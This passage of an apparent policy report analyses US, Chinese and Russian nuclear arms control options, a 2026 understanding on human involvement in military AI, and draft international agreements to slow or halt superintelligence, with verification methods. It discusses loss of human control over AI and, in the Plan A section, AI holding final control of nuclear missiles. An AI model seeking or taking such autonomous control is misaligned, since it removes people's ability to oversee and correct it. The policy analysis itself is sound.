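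The promise of a dialogue is more of a change, because China had resisted any three-way discussion of nuclear weapons. But the declaration doesn't set a date for the dialogue, name the participants, limit any weapons or provide for verification. The 2025 white paper had already acknowledged China's interest in reducing nuclear risks, so Xi conceded little by agreeing to discuss them, and he didn't agree to the arms talks Trump had wanted.

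The declaration also leaves out AI and the wars in Ukraine and Iran. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Putin acknowledged afterward that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, while Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. If their officials produce a schedule and specific measures, the declaration could be the start of a long-term plan. For now, it is even vaguer than the Basic Principles of 1972, which at least named the kinds of behavior each side should avoid.

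### What Trump and Xi agreed about military AI

The understanding on military AI came from a separate meeting that day between Trump and Xi. Putin wasn't there, and Russia isn't a party to the understanding.

The American account comes from Bessent, who described the understanding in a television interview the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". The first wording could cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a large attack.

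In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control. The article presents this as Xi's own view and doesn't mention military decisions or an agreement. Trump told NBC only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

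These accounts are compatible, since Xi may well have accepted a rule on military AI that Chinese officials chose not to publicize. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. If a Chinese system started a major operation by itself, the United States would have trouble showing that China had broken a promise.

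The new understanding covers more kinds of military action than the Lima statement but may be less strict, because Bessent spoke of human *involvement* where Biden and Xi spoke of human *control*. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision but doesn't really control it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine. He also said that China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its opponents. That goal conflicts with giving officers enough time to think.

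The two presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". American arms controllers usually use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has much reason to strike first or build more weapons. The Chinese scholar Li Bin, whose work Peczeli and colleagues summarize, finds that some Chinese experts use the term this way too, while others use it to mean stable relations in general. The action plan could therefore be mostly about trade.

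### Launch notices and crisis centers

ECFR suggests that the nuclear dialogue could begin with each country notifying the others before it tests certain missiles or launches a space rocket. The United States and Russia already have such an agreement, as do China and Russia, so the main gap is between the United States and China. The American–Soviet agreement of 1988 is still the model. It requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and expected landing area. Officers who see a launch can then compare it with the notice.

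An attacker could send a false notice, but a large attack would be hard to pass off as a single missile on an announced path. China has sometimes given launch notices voluntarily, including before its missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. ECFR takes this as a sign that Beijing sees their value, although Beijing has rejected calls for new agreements. If an agreement required notices, an unannounced launch would be a reason to ask questions at once, whereas it means very little while notices are optional.

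The United States and Russia each run a nuclear risk reduction center, an office staffed around the clock that exchanges notices and other messages with its counterpart. On 11 September 2001, American officials used theirs to assure the Kremlin that US forces had gone on alert because of the terrorist attacks, not because of Russia. ECFR proposes that China set up its own center. The idea has some support from the specialists in the forecasting survey described earlier, who rated a secure crisis network among all nuclear-armed states the most effective of six policies. But a network works only if the other side answers, and after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defense minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A center staffed by duty officers could at least receive a message when ministers won't talk, though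 it couldn't make Chinese leaders reply.

### A shared ceiling of 700

A more ambitious idea is for the United States, Russia and China all to observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. ECFR cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to pass 700 even if it puts a missile in every launcher it has. China could therefore accept the limit without giving up any current plan, and would gain formal equality with the other two.

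For the same reason, the ceiling would hardly restrain China at first, though it would matter later if Chinese leaders were tempted to keep building. It also wouldn't give Beijing the deep American and Russian cuts it says must come first, because both countries have already operated under the limit for years.

A ceiling on missiles and bombers doesn't cap warheads. New START allowed 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, an average of about 2.2 each. If a country loaded an average of four, the same 700 could carry 2,800. Russia and the United States both have stored warheads they could add, while China has far fewer. A promise to limit only missiles and bombers would therefore not cover the fastest way for the two larger powers to expand their deployed forces.

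ECFR warns that the arrangement could become unstable without a formal verification system. If American analysts thought they saw a 720th Chinese missile, China could deny it, and there would be no agreed way to settle the dispute.

### Amy Woolf's four options

Amy Woolf considers what the United States could do after New START and weighs four approaches.

| Option | What Washington would do | Main weakness |
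|---|---|---|
| Resume negotiations with Russia | Seek a new treaty that limits missiles, bombers and warheads, and perhaps keep to the old limits in the meantime | China stays outside, and US forces might need to grow in response to it |
| Include China | Open three-way arms control talks | China refuses, and its priorities would probably differ anyway |
| Pause arms control | Modernize US nuclear forces first and negotiate later | Rivals may build more instead of making concessions |
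| Engage without seeking a treaty | Have leaders agree on principles while expert groups work out practical measures | Russian and Chinese arsenals can keep growing |

Supporters of a pause argue that a stronger American arsenal would give Russia and China a reason to bargain. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this. The United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, and four years later the Soviet Union agreed to ban the whole class. But a new Soviet leader had come to power in between, so the deployment doesn't fully explain the agreement. Kimball and others expect a buildup to lead to more weapons on every side.

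Woolf prefers the last option. Trump likes to deal with other leaders in person, and an approach without a treaty would not restrict his nuclear modernization program. The expert groups would work on crisis communications, launch notices and rules to prevent accidents between armed forces. She accepts that this would do little to limit the growth of arsenals in the near term, but hopes it would help prepare for later talks.

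Shenzhen has roughly supplied the statement of principles in Woolf's plan, but the plan's expert groups don't exist yet. They could also be fragile. The United States and Russia created two such groups in 2021 as part of a Strategic Stability Dialogue, which Fella and colleagues describe. The dialogue hasn't met since January 2022, the month before the invasion of Ukraine. Talks that stop when relations collapse can't help when they are most needed, unless they have already produced something that works without further meetings, such as a staffed crisis center.

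### Albertson's treaty without new ceilings

Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, argues that Moscow and Beijing both see value in creating risks and manipulating the fear of escalation, so they have no general wish to reduce nuclear danger. On that view, a search for easy first steps will fail. He wants the United States to offer Russia a treaty that serves their narrow shared interest in not misjudging each other's forces.

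The treaty would mainly require the two sides to exchange information. Each side would declare its whole nuclear arsenal, including stored warheads, and notify the other of changes. Inspectors would visit storage sites to check the declarations, and a joint commission would handle disputes. The treaty would also cover Russia's new long-range weapons. Albertson would either drop the ceilings on deployed forces or set them safely above the New START level, so that the United States could respond to China. The treaty would last five years, with an option to extend it for five more.

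Inspections can be useful even without a limit to enforce. Recent estimates of Russia's stockpile differ by about 200 warheads. American planners who can't tell which estimate is right will tend to prepare for the higher one, and Russian planners will do the same with estimates of the US stockpile. Declarations that inspectors could check would reduce the pressure on both countries to overbuild. Russia would also learn how many stored warheads the United States was putting back on its missiles.

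The hardest part would be getting Russia to agree. It has kept inspectors out since 2023, and Putin's 2025 offer did not include inspections. Albertson's proposal requires more access than New START, which did not cover stored warheads. Because the storage sites are valuable targets, Russia may refuse for the reason Coe and Vaynman identified, even though it would like to know more about American forces.

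Albertson would let the United States withdraw if China expanded its arsenal, and let Russia withdraw if the United States expanded its missile defenses. Both expansions are already under way, so unless the withdrawal clauses set high thresholds, either country could find grounds to leave almost immediately. The treaty would need a two-thirds majority in the US Senate. Albertson expects the lack of tight ceilings to help win those votes, because senators couldn't complain that the treaty left the country unable to respond to China.

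Albertson would pair this with a simpler proposal from the United States, Britain and France to Russia and China, under which all five would share information about their nuclear weapons and allow limited visits. If Russia joined and China refused, he thinks China's isolation would show the world that it was the obstacle, though he admits that China would still decide according to its own interests.

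### Unequal arsenals, missile defense, and Britain and France

China's arsenal is still much smaller than the American or Russian one, so an equal percentage cut would leave China proportionally just as far behind, while an equal ceiling would either require deep American and Russian cuts or let China build up. Wu Riqiang, another Chinese scholar whom Peczeli and colleagues summarize, writes that China has traditionally put building its forces and keeping them secret ahead of reassuring others. He thinks China should now stop seeing arms control as a means to restrain it, and instead recognize what it shares with the other nuclear powers.

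Some American planners want enough weapons to deal with Russia and China together, which could also complicate a three-way agreement. If the United States insisted on matching the other two combined and Russia asked for the same, the agreement would need *a* ≥ *r* + *c* and *r* ≥ *a* + *c*, where *a*, *r* and *c* are the American, Russian and Chinese totals. Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2*c*, so both can be met only if China has no weapons.

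A lasting limit among three countries would be easier to reach if they cared less about destroying each other's missiles. Plans to do so, known as counterforce, make equal numbers seem necessary because the number of weapons required grows with the number of enemy weapons to destroy. A country that wants only second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, doesn't have to match anyone's total.

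Missile defense makes it harder for the weaker side to accept low numbers. In a hypothetical case, a country has 700 missiles and expects only one in ten to survive a first strike, leaving 70 to retaliate. If the attacker's defenses could stop 50 of those, only 20 would get through. To get 70 through again, the country would need 120 survivors and therefore 1,200 missiles, which gives it a reason to build 500 more.

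That is roughly the fear behind Russian and Chinese objections to Golden Dome, the missile defense system that Trump announced in 2025. In May of that year, the two governments jointly said that offensive and defensive weapons can't be treated separately. American officials present the system as protection for the country, and Albertson says that Russia and China rejected earlier American offers of restraint on missile defense. Russia has developed Poseidon and a nuclear-powered cruise missile to get around such defenses. When an American official proposed adding these to New START, a retired Russian general replied that he would then bring up the American orbital drone. Negotiators can expect that whenever one side asks to include a new system, the other will ask to include one in return.

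Russia has long wanted Britain and France to take part in any wider agreement, because it sees their warheads as belonging to the same alliance as the American ones. Britain and France answer, as China does, that their arsenals are too small. They also worry that the United States might make concessions on Ukraine to get a nuclear deal with Russia.

ECFR argues that Britain and France could join the smaller measures without giving up much, and that this might make it easier for China to join. Both already announce their missile launches under a voluntary international code, so Russia's demand to include them could be fairly easy to meet for launch notices. New crisis centers would also give them a secure link to Moscow. The five countries have had a forum to discuss nuclear risks for over fifteen years, although Fella and colleagues report that lower-ranking officials now attend.

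Limits on weapons would be much harder to negotiate than launch notices or crisis centers, because the three governments disagree about whose arsenals should count and who should cut first. Washington wants China included, Beijing wants American and Russian cuts first, and Moscow wants the British and French arsenals taken into account. Launch notices and crisis centers avoid this deadlock because a country can take part whatever the size of its arsenal.

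## What would a lasting agreement on AI contain?

The official US–China dialogue on AI has produced no limit on the technology itself. Researchers outside government have drafted whole agreements. The drafts differ mainly on whether countries should stop advancing AI or advance it slowly together, and on whether scientists should publish new methods or stop looking for them.

### A ban on superintelligence

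*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the advance of general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction.

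The draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, and developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which inspectors can count.

| Training run | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
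| Medium | 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Large | Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ | Banned |

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Running at full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A banned training run on a hidden cluster just below the limit would therefore be very slow.

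The ceiling is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much training as the draft would allow, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. Developers could also build specialized systems for medicine or self-driving cars, sometimes above the ceiling with permission. The main loss would be future improvements to general-purpose AI.

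That loss could be large if better AI would cure diseases or prevent other disasters. The experts in the forecasting survey described earlier put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at roughly 0.25% a year. If advanced AI would have eliminated that risk, a 20-year delay would mean accepting about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and extinction would be much worse than the catastrophe in the survey. On those numbers, a 20-year halt is worthwhile if it removes most of the danger from AI. But the 10% summarizes widely varying opinions, and a halt looks much less attractive to someone whose estimate is 0.1%.

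### Why the draft also bans research

A limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose 10²⁴ operations is the most anyone can safely use today. After about 4.2 years, a developer could get the same result with 10²² operations, which 16 H100s can perform in a week. The government would then have to monitor small clusters all over the country, and eventually home computers.

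If a research ban slowed progress to a tenth of that pace, the same erosion would take about 42 years, which is why the draft restricts research as well as training. The research restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Members would have to stop anyone under their control from funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited work.

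This is probably the hardest part of the draft to carry out. A secret training run needs thousands of chips, but a few people with ordinary computers might find a better algorithm, and Scher and colleagues accept that intelligence agencies could miss a group that small. Progress also comes in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Other approaches to AI might need far less compute from the start.

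A research ban would also raise free speech problems in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen works it out. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. It might have done so after the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case.

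### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would run it from day to day, and either government could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. These rules would make it hard for an international official to take control of AI.

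Other countries have less protection. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Short-notice visits to suspected sites also need the Council's agreement, so Washington or Beijing could block a visit to its own territory. Scher and colleagues keep the veto, unlike Baruch, and rely partly on each government's own intelligence gathering, which doesn't need the other's consent.

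Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips, or the machines that make them, from members. If they pursued superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, then escalate to disrupting the work in other ways. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived with four nuclear-armed states outside it, but Scher and colleagues think an AI agreement couldn't survive even one outside country building superintelligence, because they consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a massive nuclear exchange.

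They also acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, expose some secrets to inspectors, hurt the technology industry and create tools that an authoritarian government could abuse. On the last point, they argue that the present course is worse, since one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. That argument depends on their prediction of when superintelligence will arrive. If it is much further off than they think, countries would live with the surveillance for decades and get little protection in return.

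The draft's focus on training may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues chose it because they judged in August 2025 that existing models couldn't do much to advance AI research by themselves. Once models can, an agreement would also have to control how people use them, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

### Plan A: slow down and publish

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, shares the fear of uncontrolled superintelligence but recommends a different agreement. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a detailed story about what governments should do, which the group presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that gives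 both countries time to make their systems safe without worrying that the other is racing ahead.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing for Plan A, explains its steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Under the plan, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones, then move the chips to licensed data centers that each side can audit. Private companies keep training and selling AI there, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together and by the same amount. The countries pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and then use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

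Companies would also have to publish their training methods. The AI Futures Project calls this "total research transparency" and expects it to help outside scientists spot dangerous practices. Publication would also remove much of the reason to race for a secret advantage and let companies in more countries catch up.

Even with the slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. To keep growth from upsetting the balance of power, the plan caps robots as well as chips. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* broadly supports the plan but expects growth of only 30–60% a year. It considers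 the robot cap the hardest part to negotiate, because a per-person limit would favor the United States compared with current numbers, while a limit based on current numbers would favor China.

If AI below the ceiling produces rapid growth, much of the objection about lost benefits no longer applies to Plan A. Alexander also gives several reasons not to wait longer. The agreement might collapse for political reasons. A secret project might eventually become a decisive threat, although he reports an estimate that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade. Ordinary hardware might eventually become powerful enough to train dangerous AI. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would continue in the meantime.

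At the end of Alexander's story, governments give AI systems final control over nuclear missiles once they are very sure the systems are aligned, so that no leader can launch the missiles without good reason. That would go against the principle of human control that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. A government that wanted to keep that principle could still adopt the earlier parts of the plan, but it would need another way to protect the agreement from future leaders.

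### Should scientists publish or stop?

Plan A requires companies to publish the kind of knowledge that Scher and colleagues would stop researchers from producing. One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, argued that scientists might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that no limit on data centers would help after that. The critic wanted American and Chinese officials inside each other's laboratories and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods.

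Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments learned of such an algorithm in secret, each could run it without telling the other. Publishing the algorithm has a similar weakness, since everyone would learn of it, including governments outside the agreement.

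Plan A includes some measures to slow the improvement of algorithms. The same team also describes a "Plan S", a nearly complete pause in which AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning and progress slows at least tenfold. Kokotajlo says it might be better than Plan A. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* says a taboo would probably not be enough, and that a tenfold slowdown would probably require massive surveillance because the line between permitted and forbidden research would be much less clear than for cloning.

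### The danger of growing compute

Tom Davidson, who is mostly sympathetic to Plan A, criticizes it in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The plan holds back software while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal failed, all those chips would be available for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and rapidly build better successors.

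The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make such an explosion about five times faster. One that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Growing compute weakens the pause in Gan's model for the same reason.

Plan A proposes that the United States and China each make their data centers vulnerable to attack or shutdown by the other. The United States would put nearly all of its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept authorizing them. If one side cheated, the other could destroy or disable the cheater's data centers, but would expect to lose its own.

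Davidson mainly doubts that a government would really attack after a violation, as this arrangement requires. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, works if leaders decide not to attack. If the United States cheated, China could respond only by giving up its own data centers, and the Americans might already have copied their new models to another site. To prevent quick rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that a country could use this power even if nobody had cheated. For example, China might gain by wrecking both countries' data centers if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did.

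The review *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that a faster intelligence explosion may not be more dangerous, because scientists would know more about alignment by the time it began. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of losing control of AI, but not to the fear of a rival. A government that might fall hopelessly behind in 14 hours has a strong reason to strike first, even if its rival understands its own AI systems well.

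Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. He isn't sure this would be safer, because software leaks to secret projects more easily and AI that improves this way may be harder to understand. But governments could add chips later if software proved too risky, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing data centers. A limit on chips therefore looks like the better starting point for an agreement meant to prevent war. The draft by Scher and colleagues would similarly let its Executive Council cap the number of AI chips produced each year.

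### Unequal starting positions

Figures that Forethought takes from Plan A show how much the agreement would change the balance:

| Share of the world's AI compute | Before the deal | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| All other countries | 12% | 45% |

Under Plan A, the American advantage over China would shrink from tenfold to less than twofold, and China would also have access to American methods. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that China would accept because its present situation is terrible, and that Chinese leaders will realize this as AI improves and the United States stays ahead.

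The same features make the plan hard to sell in Washington. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions most attractive to Beijing are those Washington is most likely to refuse, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The two governments could share a fear of uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should be ahead. Under Plan A, the United States would be what bargaining theory calls the declining state. To agree to it, the United States would have to believe that a race was more dangerous than losing most of its lead. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that governments adopt something like their plan at 5–20%.

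A simple freeze, such as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, would shift the balance less, because the United States would keep more chips and China wouldn't receive new American research. The United States would still have to stop using that advantage to build better models.

The plans also differ in how much they trust governments. Séb Krier objects that Plan A gives states the tools for repression while focusing mainly on the danger of powerful companies. Plan A's reply is that American officials can already look inside data centers and force companies to cooperate, and that publication would let everyone else see too. This answers part of the objection, but a president with the legal power to monitor a company still has to use it, whereas monitoring equipment in every data center would already be running. Publication would also protect people less in China, where the government controls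 much of what they can read. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* favors having many outside auditors and scientists test systems openly, partly because trusting a single regulator would be risky.

### Sharing benefits and building AI together

Some designs try to attract members with benefits instead of relying mainly on fear. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and keep AI chips from states that would undercut the rules. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology under international control. The allies could start without China because they control much of the chip supply. Starting without China is also a weakness in a peace plan, because Beijing would probably see a group of rivals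 that denies it chips as another form of containment.

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign launched in 2024, wants the United States and China to lead the world toward a much stronger treaty. Countries would write it at something like a constitutional convention, with votes weighted toward the more powerful, so that no single government could block the whole text. A new global organization would then control the most dangerous AI and develop safe AI jointly. The proposal shares the ambition of the 1946 Baruch Plan and its main difficulty, which is that the strongest countries would have to accept decisions they had voted against.

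Other countries might also build advanced AI together without either superpower. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could build leading models and needs to do so to protect its members' sovereignty, security and economies. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute. A joint project could give smaller countries more influence over a later treaty, but by itself it would add a competitor to the race. Scher and colleagues would permit joint development of superintelligence only much later, because they think an international laboratory wouldn't know how to align it either.

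| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Plan A | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it prohibits | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | AI above a ceiling that rises over time | Advanced AI that breaks members' safety rules |
| What it permits | Existing models and approved specialized systems | Commercial AI below the ceiling | Regulated development |
| Who joins | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | The United States and China, with other countries in a lesser role | The United States and its allies first |
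| What the United States gains | Protection from a rival's superintelligence | The same protection, with faster growth | A lead shared with allies |
| What China gains | A halt to American progress | Time and knowledge to catch up | Little unless it joins |
| How it ends | When the dangers look manageable, with no fixed date | Around 2040 if alignment succeeds | No fixed end |

### Which parts need a treaty?

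Companies and governments could do some of this on their own. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that month that he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

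A company can let evaluators in without anyone else's permission. Coordination is harder, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, and an agreement among competitors to hold back products may break antitrust law. A national law could solve both problems within one country. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Kokotajlo is more optimistic about acting first. He proposes that the United States regulate its own companies and then invite China to do the same, since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. The United States could reconcile the two views by adopting limits first and lifting them if China refuses to match them.

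Governments can also publish safety tests, protect whistleblowers, share AI services and restrict chip exports without a treaty. They need a binding agreement for promises that are safe only if the other side makes them too, such as limiting training, admitting foreign inspectors to data centers and letting a rival switch off chips. Each country would also need new domestic laws, and the US government might have to compensate companies whose chips it moved or took. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a state party, so Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement modeled on the one that lets international inspectors into Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

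A smaller first agreement could require both governments to give notice of very large training runs and to observe a temporary ceiling set well above current models. It would do little to stop dangerous AI at first, but each side would give up less, and the two governments would learn whether they could agree on definitions. Scher and colleagues also favor starting with openness and confidence building before a full halt.

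### What Russia would gain or lose

Neither US–China plan gives Russia a role that matches its nuclear arsenal. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, Russia has no seat on the original Executive Council. In Plan A, it would presumably be one of the countries that Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". These observers would follow the rules in return for access to AI, data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth. Alexander says the plan doesn't strictly need these countries, because none of them can do much with AI.

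Russia could still benefit. It is unlikely to win an AI race, so a limit on the leaders would set it back less than them. A halt would also reduce the chance that American AI becomes able to find Russian mobile missiles and submarines. That would help preserve the value of Russia's nuclear weapons, the one field in which it is America's equal. Plan A offers less of this protection, because American AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s.

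In return, Russia would have to open its data centers to inspectors and accept that it might never catch up. If it stayed out, it would lose access to many ordinary processors as well as AI chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would need authorization to sell it any chip made with 28-nanometer technology or better. Moscow might see that as an economic blockade organized by Washington and Beijing.

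Russia's nuclear weapons would also limit how the coalition could enforce its rules. Members might threaten to disable a secret data center in a weaker country, but an attack on one in Russia could start a nuclear war. The coalition would have to rely mainly on denying Russia chips, which might work as long as Russia needed to import them. Mongolia borders Russia as well as China, so Plan A would also put American data centers within reach of a country that had little say in the deal.

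A seat on the council would give Russia more reason to cooperate, and Scher and colleagues allow for new members. But because the council decides by consensus, Russia could then block a lower training limit until the United States made concessions on another issue, such as missile defense. Washington and Beijing could avoid that by giving Russia a vote only on matters that affect its own facilities. They could also offer it guaranteed access to AI services and promise not to use AI to track its nuclear forces. That promise would probably matter most to Moscow, but it would be very hard to verify.

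## How could each side check that the others comply?

A pledge not to track Russia's missiles with AI would be worth little if Russia couldn't check it. Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, doesn't have to be perfect. It has to reveal cheating early enough for the other side to respond. If a government takes time *D* to detect a violation and time *L* to respond, and the cheater needs time *B* to gain a decisive advantage, the agreement is safe only when

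D + L < B.

A 1989 American assessment of the planned START treaty, cited by Gan, distinguished collecting information from judging whether a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. The time available to detect a violation can also shrink. In Gan's example of an AI pause, inspectors who need ten months to discover a secret program are fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

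### Breakout with nuclear weapons

Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how many stored warheads the United States could add to its existing forces now that New START has expired:

| US force | Warheads it could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to about 800 | Days or weeks for those already stored at bomber bases |
| Submarines | About 400 to 500 | Many months, because each submarine must return to port |
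| Land-based missiles | Up to about 400 | No overall estimate, but several years to refill 50 empty silos |

Russia could add roughly 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds to its bombers.

An increase of that size would be serious, but it wouldn't help either country find the other's submarines at sea. The other side could still retaliate if attacked, and it would have time to load more warheads of its own. It is therefore acceptable for inspectors to take months. New START didn't even limit the fastest way to add warheads, which is to load more onto bombers, because it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

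### How New START counted missiles

New START combined several simple checks. Each side gave the other full data on its forces every six months and sent notices of changes in between, about 2,000 a year according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. Every missile and heavy bomber had a serial number in a shared database. Each side also had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory, and could keep mobile missiles only at certain kinds of sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*.

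Inspectors then checked the declarations. Each side could make 18 visits a year, up to ten to bases with deployed weapons and up to eight to sites with only non-deployed ones, as the State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* records. Both countries used all 18 in 2011, according to its *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

Suppose Russia had secretly built 20 extra mobile missiles. It would have had to move them out of the factory without giving notice, in view of American satellites, and then keep them away from every base that inspectors might visit. If an inspector found one, its serial number wouldn't match the database. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* concludes that these checks together would reveal any militarily significant breach. Spare missiles would also have been of limited use, because New START capped launchers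 at 800, including empty ones.

Inspectors at a base picked a missile at random and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads, since the inspectors needed only the number. Suppose Russia had overloaded a tenth of its missiles and inspectors checked one missile on each of ten visits a year. The chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, in one year and about 88% over two years. If Russia had overloaded only one missile in fifty, the yearly chance would fall to about 18%, but the extra warheads would also matter much less.

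Without inspections, American officials had to infer the warhead count from satellites and other intelligence. In January 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the State Department reported that it couldn't verify the number precisely, but that any earlier excess was not militarily significant. The Federation of American Scientists thinks inspectors are unlikely to return soon and suggests that countries use government and commercial satellites to count silos, mobile launchers and bombers. The country being observed could help by parking its launchers in the open when a satellite is due. Satellite counts could help verify a limit on missiles and bombers like the shared ceiling of 700, but they would be a weak check on warheads.

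### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

Stored warheads are harder to count than missiles because they can sit in any guarded bunker, while a missile needs a silo, a large truck or a submarine. A treaty that covered stored warheads, as Albertson proposes, would need inspectors inside those bunkers.

Under an agreement to destroy warheads, inspectors would also have to check that each warhead was real, because a country could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. This hardly matters under a cap on deployed weapons, since a dummy on a missile counts toward the country's limit. Inspectors could test an object by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement could reveal the warhead's design.

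One solution is an instrument that measures an object's radiation and shows only a green or red light. The host then has to trust that the instrument isn't storing the measurement, and the inspector has to trust that the host hasn't rigged the light. Another solution is to compare the object with a warhead that both sides accept as real, perhaps one that inspectors have chosen from a deployed missile.

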